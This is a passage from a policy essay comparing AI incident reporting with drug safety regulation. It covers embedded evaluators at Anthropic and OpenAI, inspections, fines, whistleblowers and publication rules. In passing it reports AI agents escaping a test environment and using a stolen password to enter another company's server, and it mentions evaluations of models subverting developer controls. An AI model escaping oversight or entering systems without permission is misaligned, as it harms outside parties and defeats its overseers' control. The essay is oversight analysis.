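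The Carnegie report lists this triage among the design choices California will have to make early. One of its writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, so the office is gaining some expertise. Another writer has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI, according to Ziosi's list of contributors. A state office will have trouble competing with the companies for people who can tell a serious incident from a harmless one.

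### Outside evaluators as a test of inspection

Inspectors found safety reports that Roche had left unread and others that Novo Nordisk had discarded. No American state can send inspectors into an AI company for similar checks. Since October, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their offices, which gives some idea of what inspection could look like and where a voluntary version falls short.

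In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and said their job would include reporting incidents. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and share their conclusions.

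Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic, which can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

A month later, OpenAI announced its own scheme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four groups. Apollo Research is examining whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire is analysing models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing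 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

The table compares the two best-documented arrangements with an FDA inspection.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | FDA inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, with internal tools | Agreed topics and pre-approved employees | Safety records and the documents behind them |
| Right to publish | Yes, with no company veto | Yes, two reports | The FDA decides |
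| Redaction | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can request it, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | The FDA decides |
| Who can end it | Anthropic | Ends after four months | The company cannot |

On 5 November, METR published its first major assessment under the new arrangement, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did this to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had been made, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

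That right is valuable because it lets readers of the assessment know that much of the evidence is missing. Nobody reading a list of stapler injuries in the FDA's device database could have known that. But readers still can't check METR's conclusions. A government inspector could avoid this problem by sending the full version to the regulator and a redacted one to the public.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to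 speak to more people, and that it expects to work more closely with them over time.

In the Hugging Face case, the logs could show what the agents did in May, but only messages between employees or interviews with them could show who knew about it and why the news never reached the leaders who dealt with the July outage. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and seems right to conclude that the scheme is welcome but does not fulfil Altman's promise.

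Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the restrictions on its work as essential to the project. In early December, Nightingale's researchers suggested that those restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) is the harshest criticism of the whole approach. It argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can take away its authority at any time. The staff shortage may ease, since METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. METR also opened its report by stating how much Anthropic had removed, which an evaluator controlled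 by the company would be unlikely to do.

The point about authority is much harder to answer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how dependence on companies shaped that earlier exercise. METR offered companies a "silent exit option" and contested relatively few redactions, partly to maintain good relations, though it stands by its conclusions. FDA inspectors don't have to make these compromises, because Novo Nordisk had no power to make them leave.

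The main job of the FDA's inspectors is to compare the incidents in a company's records with the ones it reported to the government. None of the tasks OpenAI has described includes this comparison, but it would be fairly easy to add. An inspector would need a list of the reports the developer had sent, a random sample of logs, the alerts that staff had dismissed, and freedom to interview anyone. Dismissed alerts deserve special attention because OpenAI's staff looked into the 27 June alert and let the agents continue.

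California may soon have people who could inspect AI developers. Governor Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. According to Newsom, the November recommendations would make outside oversight mandatory. The state should choose the inspector and give it a legal right of entry. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as it will in Illinois, a lenient auditor is more likely to be rehired.

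An ordinary inspection may not be enough after a serious incident. GovAI recommends mandatory independent investigations of the worst incidents and near misses. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes, and wanted the law to require it if companies would not agree. With such access, the August researchers could have asked what OpenAI's employees knew in May, which the terms of their investigation excluded.

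### Penalties, relief and liability

Inspections also make penalties more effective by raising the chance of getting caught. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue discovers an escape and expects that reporting it would force a pause in training, at a cost of $300 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million is too small to affect that decision. Even a fine of 3% of revenue, or $600 million, would not be enough if the developer had only a 20% chance of getting caught, because the expected fine for staying silent would be $120 million. If inspections raised the chance to 60%, the expected fine would be $360 million, and reporting would be cheaper.

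The figures are invented, but drug companies and AI developers do face different risks when they report. A drug company mostly risks losing sales of one product. An AI developer may fear that a report will delay its next model while competitors carry on. It might accept a delay more readily if it knew that its competitors also had to report escapes and would face the same scrutiny.

GovAI suggests trying out "safe harbor arrangements", which protect companies that report early and candidly. These should cover the report but not all of the company's conduct. A sensible version would copy the drug rule that a report is not an admission of fault. It would also reduce, but not cancel, the fine for a developer that discovers a report is overdue and files it before anyone asks.

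The reduction should also depend on whether the developer fixes the problem. GovAI wants developers to draw up plans to correct failures, and someone to check that they carry them out. Novo Nordisk closed its investigation while its new procedure still contained the old mistake, so a written plan is not good evidence that a problem has been fixed. An inspector could rerun the kind of test in which the agents escaped and see whether they escape again. This would be much quicker than checking a drug company's fix by waiting for more patients to phone its call centre.

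Some of the discussion in Congress has been about liability. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley asked why developers should not pay for the damage their systems cause, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) also describes a lawsuit that an advocacy group filed the day before the hearing under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

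Liability works well for compensating victims who know who harmed them, but it is poor at revealing near misses, because nobody can sue over damage that did not happen. It also gives a company's lawyers a reason to discourage frank written accounts. At the same hearing, METR's president, Chris Painter, stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A liability rule would produce those facts slowly, one lawsuit at a time. Congress could make developers pay for damage and still require reports, provided a report could not serve as an admission.

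### Employees

Employees matter more in AI than in the drug industry because there are fewer other witnesses. But the people at OpenAI who saw the warning signs in May and June had no obvious wrongdoing to report. Different people had noticed odd things in different places, and whistleblower protection would not have helped them connect their observations.

Drug law handles this better because the reporting deadline can start when any employee learns of a case, which gives drug companies good reason to train all staff to pass possible cases to one safety department. An AI developer could have a similar safety desk, and all staff would have to report any broken limit to it within a day. Its head would be responsible for the whole reporting system, like Europe's qualified person for pharmacovigilance, and would also need the authority to stop a test. Such a desk could have connected what OpenAI's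 staff saw in May with the June alert.

Employees also need a way to report incidents outside the company when managers ignore the internal reporting desk. California should add its Office of Emergency Services to the recipients covered by its whistleblower protections, and extend those protections to contractors. New York needs its own whistleblower protection clause.

A worried employee at OpenAI takes a risk by going to evaluators inside the company. NPR reported that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI may want this rule to protect confidential information, but it would make it very hard for employees to complain anonymously. Any law that gives inspectors access to developers should let employees speak to them privately.

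Rewards would help only if penalties were larger. A one-fifth share of California's maximum fine is $200,000, which is poor compensation for losing a career in a small industry where most employers know each other. The same share of a $50 million fine would be $10 million. Rewards could also attract exaggerated claims, but an inspector with access to the logs could check most of them fairly quickly, whereas the judges in Helen Ge's case had no such way to check her claims.

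### Publication

The FDA publishes individual drug reports because they help doctors and researchers and give almost nobody the means to do harm. A report that a drug damages the liver, for example, doesn't make it easier to injure someone. But a detailed account of how AI agents escaped from a test environment could help a hacker get into the same software elsewhere, or reveal to competitors something about how the developer trains its models. These risks justify delaying the publication of some details, but not California's permanent exemption from public records requests.

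A law could set different publication times for the basic facts of an incident and the technical details. Within days of receiving an expedited report, the state would publish the developer's name, the model, the date and a sentence or two on what happened. It would publish the technical account once the developer or the software's maker had fixed the weakness, or after a set period such as 90 days, unless it found a specific reason to wait longer. Other developers may need the details sooner to check their own systems. They could receive them in confidence, which would serve GovAI's aim of spreading lessons across the industry.

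Commercial secrets are harder to handle because fixing a bug doesn't make them safe to publish. The redactions in METR's November assessment covered secrets of this kind. But an incident report doesn't need nearly as much secret information as a study of how fast a company's research is progressing. A developer can report that an agent used a stolen password to enter another company's server without revealing how it trained the agent.

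Publishing incident totals would also make a developer that searched its logs carefully look worse at first than a careless one. Publishing the number of runs and the results of the planted-incident tests next to each total would make the comparison fairer. It would also help the state decide where to send its inspectors, starting with any developer that had run millions of agents and reported no incidents.
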